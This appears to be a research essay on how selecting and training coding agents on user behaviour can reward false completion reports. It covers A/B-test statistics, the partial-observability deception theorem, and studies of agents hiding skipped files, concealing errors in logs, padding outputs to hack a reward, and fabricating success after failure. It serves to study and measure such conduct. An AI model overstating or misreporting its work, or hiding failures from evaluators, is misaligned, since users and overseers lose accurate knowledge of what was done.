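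### What the best of thirty candidates gains

Suppose a company tests 30 candidates whose scores on some metric follow a normal distribution. On average, the best candidate will score about 2.04 standard deviations above the mean. How much its real value to users improves depends on ρ, the correlation between value and the metric across candidates:

expected gain in value = 2.04 × ρ

The gain is in standard deviations of value. The same formula applies to any other trait that correlates with the metric, such as an optimistic tone. If ρ is 0.3 for value and 0.5 for optimism, the chosen model will on average be 0.61 standard deviations more valuable and 1.02 standard deviations more optimistic, even though it was not trained on user data.

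Selection can make a coding agent more or less honest, depending on how overstatement correlates with the metric. Suppose the candidates overstate their work in 10% of completion reports on average, with a standard deviation of 2 percentage points. If the correlation is 0.4, the winner will overstate its work in about 11.6% of reports (10 + 2.04 × 0.4 × 2). If users usually catch false reports and react badly, the correlation might be −0.4, and the figure would fall to 8.4%.

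The formula assumes that the candidates are independent, that each trait is linearly related to the metric, and that the company releases the top scorer. But GitHub's engineers build new candidates from earlier ones, so the candidates resemble each other and the best one stands out less. GitHub also requires a candidate to pass other checks, and it can release none of them, as it did that summer.

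A single round of selection has a fairly weak effect, which grows only slowly as candidates are added. The winner's expected lead over the average candidate is 1.54 standard deviations with 10 candidates, 2.51 with 100 and 3.24 with 1,000. But the effect can accumulate if each round starts from the previous winner. In the example, five rounds with the same spread and correlation would raise overstatement from 10% to about 18%.

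Chance also affects the scores. If half the variation between measured scores is noise, the winner's true lead on the metric is about half its measured lead. The company would need a fresh test of the same model to get an unbiased figure.

Screening candidate models with coding tests before users try them can increase the influence of tone on which model is chosen. Models that have all passed the same tests differ less in the abilities those tests measure, so other traits, including how the models describe their work, may account for more of the remaining differences in user behaviour.

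### One model in place of three

Microsoft's November 2026 paper, *Building a Unified Inline Code Editing Model for GitHub Copilot*, shows how user behaviour can influence training without being the reward. Copilot had used separate models for completions at the cursor, nearby edits and more distant edits. The team first combined the two editing models, then added completion to the combined model.

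In training, the model writes several responses to each recorded editing situation, and each response earns a reward of 0 or 1:

- Fixed rules give 0 to responses with serious formatting errors or edits that stop working code from compiling.
- If the recorded answer is to make no edit, a response earns 1 only by making none.
- If the recorded answer contains an edit, a language-model judge scores the suggested edit from 0 to 1, and it needs at least 0.8 to pass.
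- If the model makes no edit in that case, a separate version of the judge decides whether holding back was reasonable, with a pass mark of 0.5.

Users' reactions helped define the judge's criteria for a good suggestion. The team compared the judge's verdicts with records of suggestions that users had accepted or rejected, then had an AI agent revise the judge's instructions to reduce the disagreements. After 24 rounds, the judge wrongly failed 8.4% fewer suggestions and wrongly passed 1.1% fewer on those same records.

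The A/B tests also led the engineers to change the reward. When they removed the separate completion model without further training, users accepted 22.45% fewer suggestions, and the number of accepted characters still present after 30 seconds fell by 18.99%. The engineers suspected that some suggestions were too short, so they added longer training examples and a second judge that fails incomplete code, such as a function without its body. The average insertion grew from 38 to 59 characters. Several later candidates still reduced the number of retained characters. The team acknowledges that longer suggestions can raise the count of retained characters even if users keep the same fraction of each suggestion.

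In another attempt to shape the reward, the team gave a bonus to responses with several edits, but some models hacked the reward by adding trivial comments. GitHub's completion model had padded its suggestions in the same way. The team removed the bonus and left such judgments to the language model.

### The results of 24 tests

The team put 24 candidates into A/B tests, most lasting at least a week and none more than 14 days. It counted the suggestions that each user saw, accepted, dismissed or ignored, and how many of their characters remained after 30 seconds and after five minutes. It also measured speed and the share of users who accepted suggestions on at least two days. To pass, a candidate had to achieve its intended improvement without a statistically significant decline on the other important measures.

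The table gives the results for the two released versions, with 95% margins of error. The first comparison is with the original three models. The second is with the combined editing model plus the separate completion model, and it includes changes to the editor.

| Measure | Two editing models combined | Completion added |
|---|---|---|
| Time until a suggestion appears | −6.8% ± 2.0 | −11.0% ± 1.1 |
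| Accepted suggestions | −2.6% ± 9.4 | +4.4% ± 7.4 |
| Dismissed suggestions | +16.0% ± 19.1 | −10.1% ± 9.9 |
| Characters retained after five minutes | +1.3% ± 9.6 | −2.4% ± 6.0 |
| Users accepting on two or more days | −2.5% ± 4.3 | +2.9% ± 2.5 |

Both versions were clearly faster, but the evidence on quality is weaker. In the first test, the true change in dismissals could plausibly have been anything from a 3% fall to a 35% rise, so the lack of a significant increase doesn't show that the model was harmless. In the second test, the fall in dismissals is no longer significant after a standard correction for checking twelve measures.

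That correction does not allow for the number of candidates. Suppose none of the 24 had any real effect on dismissals and the tests were independent. Each would have a 2.5% chance of showing a significant improvement by luck, so the chance of at least one such result would be

1 − 0.975²⁴ ≈ 46%

The team acknowledges that choosing a model and reporting its effect from the same test can exaggerate the effect.

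The fall in dismissals also depended on how the editor displayed the suggestions. In a separate test of the same model without the editor changes, dismissals rose by 12.2%. One of these changes, which stops an ignored suggestion from reappearing in another form, reduced dismissals by 22.4% without changing the model. Users also see an agent's work partly through its completion report, so a different report might change their behaviour by a similar amount even if the code stayed the same.

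The paper also provides rough values for ρ, if passing tests stands in for real value. Across candidates, the rank correlation between the share of multi-line completions that passed unit tests and the characters retained after five minutes was 0.22 in the first phase and 0.36 in the second. With those values, the best of 30 candidates on retained characters would be only 0.45 to 0.73 standard deviations better at passing tests than the average candidate. These estimates are very uncertain because each phase had at most ten usable experiments, and neither correlation was statistically significant. Earlier screening, which removed the weakest candidates, may also have lowered the correlations.

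### What a short A/B test can detect

Most product signals are a poor way to compare models because users who choose different models may also have different skills and tasks. Random assignment solves this problem. With enough users, the groups are similar in almost every way except the version they get, so a real difference in behaviour must come from the version.

A/B tests also use real tasks, so they can reveal problems that offline tests miss. None of the associations the Microsoft team reports between offline scores and user behaviour was statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons, so the offline tests could not have replaced the A/B tests.

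But random assignment shows only that a version changed what users did, not necessarily that it served them better. If one group's agent says "all done" and the other's admits that its work is incomplete, the test may correctly find that the first message causes fewer complaints. Adding more users makes that result more precise but doesn't show whether the refunds work. OpenAI's A/B tests had a similar weakness when they favoured the sycophantic version of GPT-4o, and the tests in which Composer's users sent fewer dissatisfied messages might have it too.

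The Microsoft team found that a model could get good results and still have faults, even visible ones. In one round of experiments on the unified model, two candidates met all the numerical criteria, but further internal testing showed that they made suggestions too often, inserted code in the wrong place and duplicated existing code. In response, the team created 19 test cases based on known failures, which it now uses to screen candidates before they reach users.

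Short tests also miss faults that take time to appear. Suppose that each day developers discover a constant share of the false completion reports they have not yet found, and that they discover half within three weeks of receiving them. If sessions are spread evenly over the test, a seven-day test would include only 11% of the eventual discoveries and a 14-day test 20%, partly because developers have little time to discover false reports from sessions near the end.

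A short test would also miss a developer who gradually stops checking the agent's work after months of confident reports.

### How makers of coding agents choose

In an A/B test of Cursor's harness, Heule and Katz tried a more expensive model for summarising long conversations. It made almost no difference to the agent's quality, so they dropped the idea. This is a good use of an A/B test, because the model was known to cost more and was worth using only if it improved the agent's real work.

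Windsurf, another coding product, compared its own model, SWE-1, with Anthropic's Claude models in a blind experiment. Users did not know which model they had, so a famous name could not influence them, and each user kept the same model so that Windsurf could measure repeat use. One measure was the number of lines per day that the agent wrote and the user accepted and kept for a fixed time. An agent scores higher on this measure if people use it often, but also if it takes 100 lines to do what another does in 40. According to InfoQ (2025), Windsurf also trained its models on user interactions in its editor, so user behaviour could influence both training and evaluation.

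Before Anthropic releases a Claude Code feature, staff and some early customers try it, and it must reach a set number of active users and a set level of retention. Cat Wu of the Claude Code team described this process to Willison (2026) in *A Fireside Chat with Cat and Thariq from the Claude Code team*. For new models, the team relies on a large set of evaluations, which it expands in response to user feedback.

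One complaint Wu mentioned closely resembles the payment example. Users dislike it when Claude Code reports that it has finished two of five parts and asks whether to continue. The team is building evaluations to catch this behaviour. An agent could avoid the complaint by finishing all five parts, but also by stopping after two without mentioning the other three. An evaluation would have to check the work itself to tell these apart.

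Users' behaviour can also be slow to reveal a decline in quality. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* describes three changes that made Claude Code worse in March and April 2026. One reduced the default amount of reasoning to make responses faster. Users complained that Claude Code seemed less intelligent, yet most kept the new default even after Anthropic made the setting easier to see. Anyone judging by their settings alone would have thought they were satisfied, but Anthropic reversed the change a month later and called it the wrong tradeoff.

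In another change, Anthropic instructed the model to keep its final responses to 100 words unless the task required more detail. It found no problem in several weeks of internal testing. After the release, performance fell by 3% on one of a broader set of evaluations, and Anthropic withdrew the instruction after four days.

These changes show how hard a decline can be to see in ordinary feedback. Anthropic began investigating complaints in early March but at first had trouble distinguishing them from normal variation. It says specific, reproducible reports from users made the fixes possible, and it now plans longer trial periods and gradual releases for changes that might make the model less capable. Anthropic does not describe the earlier changes as results of A/B tests, so they aren't evidence that such tests failed.

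## When a false report of completion earns more than a candid one

On a long task, the developer may see little of the agent's work beyond its closing message, which can be misleading. Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026) found in *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* that when agents had not opened every file they were asked to review, they hid or denied this about 80% of the time. Whether user behaviour rewards such messages depends on how often and how soon users find out, and on how they react to bad news.

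### Feedback from someone who sees part of the work

Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *When Your AIs Deceive You*, analysed what happens when an evaluator sees only part of what an agent did. The agent moves through a sequence of states *s*, and the sequence has a true value *G*(*s*). The evaluator sees only a trace of the sequence, such as a log file, and forms a belief about which sequences could have produced that trace. The evaluator then averages the values of those sequences to get the apparent value, *Ĝ*(*s*).

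The evaluator then compares pairs of traces and prefers the first with probability

σ(β[*Ĝ*(*s*₁) − *Ĝ*(*s*₂)])

where σ is the squeezing function from Span-KTO and β sets how consistently the evaluator picks the better-looking trace. A training program that assumes the evaluator saw everything will learn *Ĝ* from these choices and mistake it for *G*. It then looks for the policy with the highest average apparent value, *Ĵ*, when the company wanted the highest average true value, *J*.

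Two kinds of error separate them. The evaluator overestimates a sequence by max(0, *Ĝ* − *G*) and underestimates it by max(0, *G* − *Ĝ*). Write *E*⁺ and *E*⁻ for the averages of these errors under a policy. Lang and colleagues define two failures, each relative to a reference policy:

- *Deceptive inflation*: *E*⁺ is higher and so is *Ĵ*. The agent looks better because the evaluator overrates it more.
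- *Overjustification*: *E*⁻ is lower but so is *J*. The agent corrects an unfairly low opinion of its work, at the expense of the work.

Their example of overjustification is a doctoral student who spends a whole weekly meeting proving how much work got done, which leaves no time to discuss what to do next.

The main theorem assumes that the same states always produce the same trace. Suppose that the policy with the highest *Ĵ* is not truly the best, and that the truly best policy does not have the highest *Ĵ*. Then the first policy must show deceptive inflation, overjustification or both, relative to the second. The proof is short. For any policy,

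*Ĵ* − *J* = *E*⁺ − *E*⁻

Going from the truly best policy to the best-looking one raises *Ĵ* and lowers *J*, so the left side goes up. Either *E*⁺ must have risen or *E*⁻ must have fallen.

*Mitigating Agentic Deception via Evaluation-Side Partially Observable Games* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) restates the result as a minimum size for the evaluator's error. If five working endpoints are worth 5 and three are worth 3, an agent that stops at three can score as well as one that finishes only if the evaluator overrates it by at least 2 more than it overrates the other.

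The theorem is conditional and doesn't show whether training will find a worse policy, how much worse that policy would be, or which of the two failures it would have. It assumes unlimited comparisons and training that reaches the optimum, and its definition of deception doesn't require intent. Lang and colleagues leave out agents that tell the evaluator how things went, as a coding agent does in a completion report. One could include the report by treating its text as part of the state, but the result would then depend on how far the evaluator believes the text, which the theorem takes as given.

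### The hidden error message

In Lang and colleagues' main example, which is close to everyday coding work, an agent installs graphics drivers and then tries to install CUDA, Nvidia's software for running general calculations on graphics chips. The evaluator reads only the log. The agent can discard any error message by adding a few characters to the install command, so a failed installation leaves the same log as one the agent never attempted.

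The drivers alone are worth 1, and the drivers with CUDA are worth 11. A failed CUDA installation brings the total down to −4, or to −4 − *r* if the agent hides the failure. Suppose the evaluator sees a log that mentions only the drivers and suspects, with probability *p*, that it conceals a failure. The apparent value is then

(1 − *p*) × 1 + *p*(−4 − *r*) = 1 − *p*(5 + *r*)

An openly logged failure looks like what it is, −4. Hiding the error therefore earns more whenever

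*p* < 5/(5 + *r*)

With *r* = 5, hiding errors loses its advantage only if the evaluator suspects a hidden failure at least half the time. In small simulations, the trained agent switched from hiding errors to logging them exactly where the formula predicted.

Too much suspicion can also do harm. If CUDA installs successfully less than a third of the time, the agent should install only the drivers and stop. But a very suspicious evaluator reads the short log as a concealed failure, so training favours overjustification, in which the agent attempts the installation with full logging just to show that it is hiding nothing. A coding agent whose users doubt everything might similarly run needless tests and fill its report with their output.

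### A small model of the payment example

A simpler calculation, with invented numbers, shows when a false "all done" earns more than the candid partial report. The agent has moved three endpoints of five in both cases. Let *v* be the probability that the developer discovers the false claim within the label window, and *q* the probability that the company's system scores the candid report as dissatisfaction, for instance because the developer asks why refunds are missing. A good outcome pays 1 and a bad one pays −*k*. The average rewards are

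false claim: (1 − *v*) − *vk* = 1 − *v*(1 + *k*)

candid report: (1 − *q*) − *qk* = 1 − *q*(1 + *k*)

The false claim earns more than the candid report if and only if *v* is below *q*, whatever the value of *k*. For example, if developers discover 20% of false claims in time (*v* = 0.2), half of the candid reports count as dissatisfaction (*q* = 0.5), and *k* is 1, the false claim earns 0.6 on average and the candid report earns 0.

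Penalising all dissatisfaction more heavily makes this worse. With *k* = 3, the false claim earns 0.2 and the candid report −1, so the gap doubles from 0.6 to 1.2. The candid report incurs the heavier penalty more often because users always see its bad news.

Now suppose a discovered false claim costs *K*, while ordinary dissatisfaction still costs *k*. Candour wins only when

*v*(1 + *K*) > *q*(1 + *k*)

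In the example, *K* must exceed 4. Li and colleagues prove a condition of the same form for an ideal checker, in which the average penalty for verified deception must exceed what the agent gains from the evaluator's error.

To apply a separate penalty, a company has to distinguish complaints about false claims from other complaints, and the Qwen team's positive and negative labels don't do that. The necessary penalty also grows quickly as developers discover fewer false claims. If they discover only 5% in time, *K* must exceed 19. If developers also wrongly accuse 5% of truthful "all done" reports, then at *K* = 19 a finished job with an honest report earns an average of 1 − 0.05 × 20 = 0, no more than the candid report of unfinished work.

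### Checking, waiting and rewarding candour

Anything that makes a false claim easier to check raises *v*. A web page is quick to try, whereas testing a subscription renewal may mean waiting for a billing date. If *v* rose from 0.2 to 0.6 in the example, the false claim would earn −0.2, less than the candid report.

But *v* isn't fixed, because training can produce work whose faults are harder to find. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) gave students ten minutes to decide whether a program was correct. The students could run the program, and in a pilot they had typically written two or three simple tests. To imitate this checking, the researchers trained a model to pass the two easiest tests for each problem. After training, students approved the model's programs 14.3 percentage points more often, though the programs were barely more likely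 to be correct. The share of wrong programs that students accepted rose by 18.3 points.

The trained model's programs were less readable and contained fewer of the mistakes that people usually look for. The model was small and only ten students judged its programs, but the students had a financial incentive to be right and could test the code. A coding company that assumed its users would keep catching errors at the same rate could be wrong, because training might also make its model's errors harder to spot.

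A longer label window raises *v* because faults have more time to appear. Suppose developers eventually discover 80% of false claims, making half of those discoveries in the first three weeks, half of the remainder in the next three, and so on. In the table, *q* stays at 0.5 and *k* at 1, so the candid report always earns 0.

| Label window | False claims discovered in time | Average reward for a false claim |
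|---|---|---|
| 5 hours | 0.5% | 0.99 |
| 7 days | 16% | 0.67 |
| 30 days | 50% | −0.01 |
| 90 days | 76% | −0.52 |

The company would have to wait about a month, far longer than Cursor's five-hour training cycle, before a candid report earned more than a false one. If developers never discovered more than half of the false claims, no wait would be long enough.

In *RLHS*, Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) trained one shopping assistant on ratings given straight after the conversation and another on ratings given after a simulated outcome, such as whether the product had the feature the customer needed. A language model supplied both sets of ratings. The researchers then recruited 200 people to use the assistants and rate them from 1 to 5.

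| Measure | Trained on immediate ratings | Trained on ratings after the outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Rating before the outcome | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after the outcome | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Regret rate | 64% | 23% |

A company that looked only at immediate ratings could not have distinguished the two. The study supports longer windows, but every buyer in it learned whether the product met the requirement, which is equivalent to setting *v* to 1. In a coding product, waiting a month reveals only the faults that someone runs into.

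A company can also lower *q* by changing how it scores the user's reply to a candid report. It could treat "Now do refunds and renewals" as normal progress, and when a user complains about missing work, it could penalise the missing work but not the admission. With *q* = 0.1, the candid report earns 0.8 and beats the false claim, even though developers still discover only 20% of false claims in time.

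### Whether users learn to punish false reports

Developers have good reasons to punish overclaiming, and they sometimes do so quickly. Tang and colleagues describe agents that reported successful uploads, tests or deployments, only for the developer's next message to show that they had failed. In such cases *v* is high, and a reward based on follow-ups will favour accurate reports. Jackson and colleagues argue that real users are less forgiving than benchmarks, and in these cases they are right.

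Pull requests offer some evidence that a false report can earn less than an accurate one. Gong, Pinna and colleagues (2026), in *Analyzing Message-Code Inconsistency in AI Coding Agent-Authored Pull Requests*, compared descriptions with code changes in 23,247 pull requests by agents. Projects accepted 28.3% of those with badly mismatched descriptions and 80.0% of the others. When the researchers sorted 432 full or partial mismatches by hand, the most common kind was a description that claimed changes the agent had not made.

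Much of that gap comes from one agent, Copilot, which wrote 234 of the 406 badly mismatched pull requests. Projects accepted only 3.4% of those 234. Without Copilot, the acceptance rates calculated from the paper's figures are about 62% for badly mismatched pull requests and 82% for the others. The association remained after the researchers controlled for the agent, the type of task and the size of the change, but projects may have rejected the code for other faults.

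Many of the mismatches were also easy to spot. Gong and colleagues advise reviewers to check that the pull request contains any changes and to look for phrases such as "I'm starting to work on it". Their automatic score compares the description with the amount of code, the kinds of files and the type of task. Both the score and a busy reviewer could easily miss a pull request whose description lists five changed endpoints when the code changes only three.

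Repeated use strengthens the case for candour, because a developer who catches one false report is likely to check the next. Suppose the agent overclaims on every task. The developer starts with *v* = 0.2 and, after the first discovery, checks everything. A false claim then earns 0.6 on average while the developer still trusts the agent, and −1 afterwards. The developer is still trusting at task *i* with probability 0.8^(*i* − 1), so the average reward for that task is

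1.6 × 0.8^(*i* − 1) − 1

An agent that falsely reports completion earns a reward of 0.6 on the first task, 0.28 on the second and less than zero by the fourth. Its total is +0.38 over five tasks but −0.10 over six. A candid agent earns 0 on every task, so it does better with any developer who stays for six tasks or more.

A company that rewards each response separately doesn't make this calculation. It trains on a mixture of trusting and wary users, and in this example false claims earn more than candid reports until 37.5% of users are wary, when the average *v* reaches 0.5. If training then makes the agent more honest, developers have less reason to check its work. As they check less, *v* falls and false claims can earn more again. New users also lower the average *v* because they have not yet caught the agent making a false claim.

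Users might also learn how often an agent overclaims and discount its reports accordingly. Lang and colleagues prove that an evaluator who knows the agent's policy exactly and reasons perfectly will give the agent the right score on average, even from a partial view. They call these assumptions unrealistic.

Even if developers value completion reports correctly on average, training on individual responses can still reward a false report more than a candid one. Suppose five endpoints are worth 5, three are worth 3, and developers know that 30% of "all done" messages are false. They will value each such message at 0.7 × 5 + 0.3 × 3 = 4.4. A candid report of three endpoints gets only 3, so the false report earns more, because the true reports raise the value developers give to every "all done" message. This advantage shrinks as developers trust the messages less, but a false report earns less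 than a candid one only if developers discover that it is false.

So the argument that users will correct overclaiming holds if they can easily check the work before the company finalises the label, and if their complaint counts against the response that caused it. It also holds if they rarely punish bad news. The *q* of 0.5 is an assumption, and experienced developers may well appreciate a clear account of what is left to do. But the complaints Cat Wu described, about Claude Code stopping after two parts of five, suggest that *q* is not close to zero.

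Longer tasks weaken the first condition. Of the episodes that Tang and colleagues could see resolved, the agent corrected itself in only 3%, while 91% required the developer to object. They doubt that developers can keep reviewing everything as agents take on longer jobs and work in the background.

### The incentive to finish

So far the two missing endpoints have been a given. But the reward also affects whether the agent attempts them. Suppose an attempt to finish has a probability *e* of failing visibly, for example by breaking the checkout page, and that such a failure pays −*k*. The attempt earns

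1 − *e*(1 + *k*)

An attempt earns more than the candid report when *e* is below *q*, and more than the false claim when *e* is below *v*. With the original numbers, if the agent could only attempt the last two endpoints or admit that they were missing, training would favour the attempt at any risk below 50%. Once the agent can also falsely claim to have finished them, the limit falls to 20%. At a risk of 30%, an attempt earns 0.4 and the false claim earns 0.6, so the reward favours skipping the work and saying it is done.

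In an example from Lang and colleagues, an agent installs Python and then chooses whether to install NumPy, a library for numerical work. By default, a successful NumPy installation adds nothing to the log, so the log looks the same as if the agent had never tried. Installing Python alone is worth 1, installing both is worth 6, and a failed NumPy installation brings the total to 0. If NumPy installs successfully 80% of the time, trying is worth 4.8 on average. But if the agent stops after Python, an evaluator who sees the silent log and is 90% sure that NumPy was installed will value the work at 5.5 instead of 1. Trying to install NumPy can only lower that rating, because it might produce an error message.

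Smyth and colleagues suggest that the incentive to overclaim grows with a task's difficulty, because finishing takes more work while claiming to have finished still takes little. They did not test this possible explanation.

The two main ways to make a candid report earn more than a false one affect the incentive to finish the task differently. The table compares them with *v* = 0.2 and *k* = 1.

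| Reward | False claim | Candid report | Highest risk at which finishing still pays |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original numbers | 0.6 | 0 | 20% |
| Candour rarely penalised (*q* = 0.1) | 0.6 | 0.8 | 10% |
| Discovered false claims cost 9 (*K* = 9) | −1 | 0 | 50% |

Being lenient towards candid reports makes the agent more honest but also more willing to stop early, since admitting that a job is unfinished now earns almost as much reward as finishing it. A company that does this would need to increase the reward for completed work. Penalising false claims preserves the incentive to finish, but the company can penalise only the claims that someone discovers are false.

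## How often agents overstate completion, and whether user signals cause it

Several teams have compared coding agents' completion reports with records of what the agents did. Their estimates of how often agents mislead users range from about 2% to 80%, mostly because the teams counted different kinds of false claim in different kinds of work. These studies provide much more evidence about how common overclaiming is than about its cause, and none tested whether training on user behaviour makes it worse.

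### Reviews that skipped files

Smyth and colleagues gave agents long but feasible jobs. In each of five scenarios, the agent had to review a collection of files, for example to vet mathematical proofs or audit the security of a billing service. The model could fit all the files in its context at once, and the instructions asked the agent to report how it had scoped the review. The team ran 12 models 20 times per scenario, but Gemini 3.1 Pro refused three scenarios, which left 1,140 runs. Eight of the models were commercial and ran in their makers' own tools. The other four were open-weight models, which anyone can download, and ran in Claude Code.

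The researchers counted a file as read if the agent saw even one line that appeared nowhere else in the collection. Even by this lenient standard, agents missed at least one file in 67.9% of runs. Claude Opus 4.8 then compared each agent's final message and saved report with the list of files the agent had not read. The researchers had also planted defects in the files to see whether agents would report them.

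| What the agent did | Runs | Share of incomplete reviews | Planted defects missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read something from every file | 366 | | 32.4% |
| Skipped files and admitted it | 152 | 19.6% | 76.8% |
| Skipped files and left this out | 213 | 27.5% | 42.0% |
| Skipped files and claimed a complete review | 409 | 52.8% | 58.2% |

Agents that falsely claimed a complete review missed defects at 1.8 times the rate of agents that read something from every file. Taken together, the other agents that skipped files missed 56.7% of the defects, almost the same share as the agents that made the false claim. Skipping files, not the false claim, causes agents to miss defects, but the claim keeps the user from knowing that someone should look again.

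Within the Claude and GPT families, more capable models were no more honest once they had skipped a file. In a second experiment with six models and 1,200 runs, the researchers either required the models to hand parts of the review to subagents or prohibited them from doing so. Requiring subagents produced more complete reviews, but 83% to 100% of the reviews that were still incomplete were misleading, depending on the model.

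These rates are probably higher than in everyday use. The team made the scenarios demanding because simpler collections of files did not reliably produce the behaviour. It refined the scenarios mainly by testing Claude Opus, which may have biased the results against that model.

### False claims in ordinary work

In *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents*, Yang, He and colleagues (2026) sampled 435 work reports from real SWE-chat sessions, at most one per session, and compared each report's claims with the earlier conversation and tool records. One author annotated the reports and another verified the annotations. They found at least one false or unsupported claim in 162 reports (37%), and two or more in 100 of those.

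To learn what kinds of false claim agents make, the team used a different sample of claims, which agents had admitted were wrong or unsupported after a user challenged them. Of the 339 claims the team could classify, 69.3% overstated the success of the task. The rest mostly misreported an observation, credited work to the wrong file or version, or gave a faulty technical explanation. Because the sample includes only claims that users caught, the 69.3% doesn't show how many reports overstate success.

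In many of these cases, the agent had done real work. One agent merged a set of changes, passed 225 tests, pushed the result and reported "Done". But it had pushed to the wrong place, so the pull request the user cared about was unchanged. A reward based on those tests would have counted the session as a success.

About a third of the 339 claims overstated completeness, as in the payment example. One agent, asked to add a dropdown, updated one form and reported that all the changes were in place, but the page's separate controls for adding and editing entries still used text boxes. In another sixth, the agent treated a partial check as proof that a feature worked. One agent tested a plugin with a stand-in for the real program and assured the user that it would start without hanging, but it hung on the user's next attempt.

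Yang and colleagues also built a detector, FaithDetector, which uses GPT-6 Astra to pick out the claims in a report and compare each one with the records that preceded it. Its instructions draw on the categories of false claim from the first part of the study. On 2,356 annotated claims, it found 87.0% of the unfaithful ones, and 90.9% of the claims it flagged were unfaithful. When the researchers gave the same model the same records and asked only whether it could find any unfaithful claims, it found 59.7% of them, and 78.8% of the claims it flagged were unfaithful.

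A company could therefore catch much of this overclaiming from records it already has, without waiting for a refund to fail. The researchers caution that their annotations may share some of the detector's errors. The detector can also be too strict. It rejected a claim that an installation command had created a file because the agent had not checked for the file afterwards, even though the command had succeeded and normally creates that file.

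### How much a report of completion is worth

*Multi-step SWE* (Zeng, Liu and Lin, 2026) provides figures for calculating how likely an agent's work is to be right when it says "all done". The benchmark has 69 long tasks, each with 5 to 15 steps that build on the agent's own earlier code. Each step is a request a developer might delegate, such as upgrading an interpreter to the next version of a programming language. The agent has two to four hours for each step, and hidden tests determine whether it passes.

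The researchers ran nine models four times on each task, then sampled 2,157 steps. Claude Opus 5.5 classified the agents' last messages without knowing which model had written them or whether the step had passed. Agents reported the step as complete and named no shortcoming in 73% of passed steps and 52% of failed ones. By Bayes' rule,

odds of success after such a report = odds before × (0.73 / 0.52) ≈ odds before × 1.4

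Agents passed about 35% of steps, which is odds of 0.35/0.65, or 0.54. Multiplying by 1.4 gives odds of 0.76, so the report raises the chance of success from 35% to only 43%. If agents succeeded 90% of the time and the multiplier stayed the same, the report would raise the chance to about 93%.

When the agent ended in any other way, such as by naming a failing check or giving no final report, the chance of success was about 23%. So some agents that named a problem had passed the step.

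Some models' reports are more informative than others'. The last column is calculated from the failure rates Zeng and colleagues give for three of the models.

| Model | Steps passed | Steps passed when the report named no shortcoming | Multiplier for the odds of success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 57% | 74% | 2.1 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 49% | 62% | 1.7 |
| Grok 4.7 | 14% | 18% | 1.3 |

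The two Claude models named gaps in 68% and 52% of their failed steps, and no other model did so in more than 37%. It therefore means more when a Claude model names no gaps than when another model names none.

The 52% overstates how often agents misreport what they know. Agents typically stopped once the public tests or their own tests passed, and an agent that misreads a specification will write tests with the same mistake. In one case, an agent's page-layout program passed every public test but gave some boxes the wrong size. Only two public tests covered that feature, compared with 22 hidden tests. Other agents had evidence of a fault and dismissed it. One agent's own checking tool flagged 11 methods in its code, but the agent judged them acceptable.

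Agents rarely stopped because they ran out of time. Only 12% of failed steps came within five minutes of the limit. In 26% of failed steps, the agent named a specific problem and stopped anyway, with a median of 66 minutes left. Being lenient towards candid reports could make agents stop early like this more often.

*AgentSWE* (Wang, Qian and colleagues, 2026) used a stricter definition of a false report. Five models, working as coding agents, each attempted 25 tasks that involved building or improving other AI agents. For the building and optimisation tasks, the researchers checked each coding agent's final report against its actions, the work it delivered and the feedback it received. A report counted as unsupported only if those records contradicted it, so a later failure on hidden cases was not enough.

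Of the 61 final reports, 40 claimed the task was complete, and the records contradicted nine of these. The other 21 admitted partial work or failure, and the records contradicted none. If both kinds of report were equally likely to be false, all nine contradictions would fall among the 40 only about 1.6% of the time. This figure is rough because the same few models wrote many of the reports. Reports that claim less also contain fewer statements that the records could contradict.

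One of the nine came from Qwen3.6, which reported that its web-research agent was complete and validated and that every citation resolved. In the feedback one round earlier, both of the agent's practice cases had scored 5 out of 100, with no matching citations found. Most disappointing work didn't lead to such a contradiction. The agents the models built from scratch averaged 11.2 out of 100 on hidden cases, yet 23 of the 42 final reports on those tasks described the work as complete.

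Some of the delivered agents also overstated their results. A third group of tasks involved adding features to existing agents. Of the 33 runs that delivered anything, 13 produced an agent that reported outcomes its own logs or stored data contradicted.

### False success after an unrecoverable mistake

In *Failure as a Process*, Zhao, Li and colleagues (2026) studied when false claims arise during a task. They used 1,184 failed runs by seven models from 2025, in three harnesses, on Terminal-Bench, a set of command-line tasks. Claude Opus 4.6 drafted labels for each run, and two human annotators finalized them after reviewing the complete record.

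In 26% of the failed runs, agents fabricated success by claiming results or completion with fake evidence. In 84% of those cases, the fabrication began at or after the point from which the agent never recovered, so it was usually a response to the failure rather than its cause.

This timing fits the incentive described earlier, in which a false claim of success earns more reward than an attempt that will probably fail. It would also fit an agent that had learned to end every task with a success message. The records show when agents fabricated success, but not what in training caused this.

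### Why the rates differ

Transluce's *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* reports a far lower rate. The research lab found severe overselling in 1.8% of 4,788 SWE-chat sessions and in 0.1% of 3,627 of its own coding sessions.

| Study | What it counted | Out of | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smyth and colleagues | Skipped files that the agent hid or denied | Incomplete file reviews | 80% |
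| Zeng and colleagues | Completion reported with no shortcoming named | Failed steps | 52% |
| Yang and colleagues | At least one false or unsupported claim | Reports sampled from SWE-chat | 37% |
| Zhao and colleagues | Success claimed with fabricated evidence | Failed runs | 26% |
| Wang and colleagues | Completion claim contradicted by the agent's own records | Final reports on two kinds of task | 15% |
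| Transluce | Severe overselling | SWE-chat sessions | 1.8% |

The 37% and the 1.8% come from the same dataset, so most of the gap must come from what the teams counted. Yang and colleagues counted any unfaithful claim, however small. Transluce counted only severe cases, in which the overselling was flagrant or had serious consequences. Reporting success after reading a failing test counts as flagrant, and hiding that an untested change is now live counts as having serious consequences.

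Transluce's instructions to its judge include an example of overselling that isn't severe. An agent listed a new link in a website's sidebar as "verified working", although the page was behind a login and the agent had never seen it. Yang and colleagues could well have counted such a claim as unfaithful.

Transluce's method also guards against false alarms more than missed cases. Claude Opus 5 judged every session, then GPT-5.6 Sol argued against each verdict of severe overselling and decided whether to overturn it, which could only lower the count. Counting sessions instead of reports doesn't explain the gap, because a session can contain several reports and so has more chances to include a false one.

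Three of the higher rates cover only incomplete or failed work. Smyth and colleagues' agents misled users in 55% of all runs, counting those in which they read every file. In *Failure as a Process*, the share of all runs with fabricated evidence would be about 17% if no successful run contained any.

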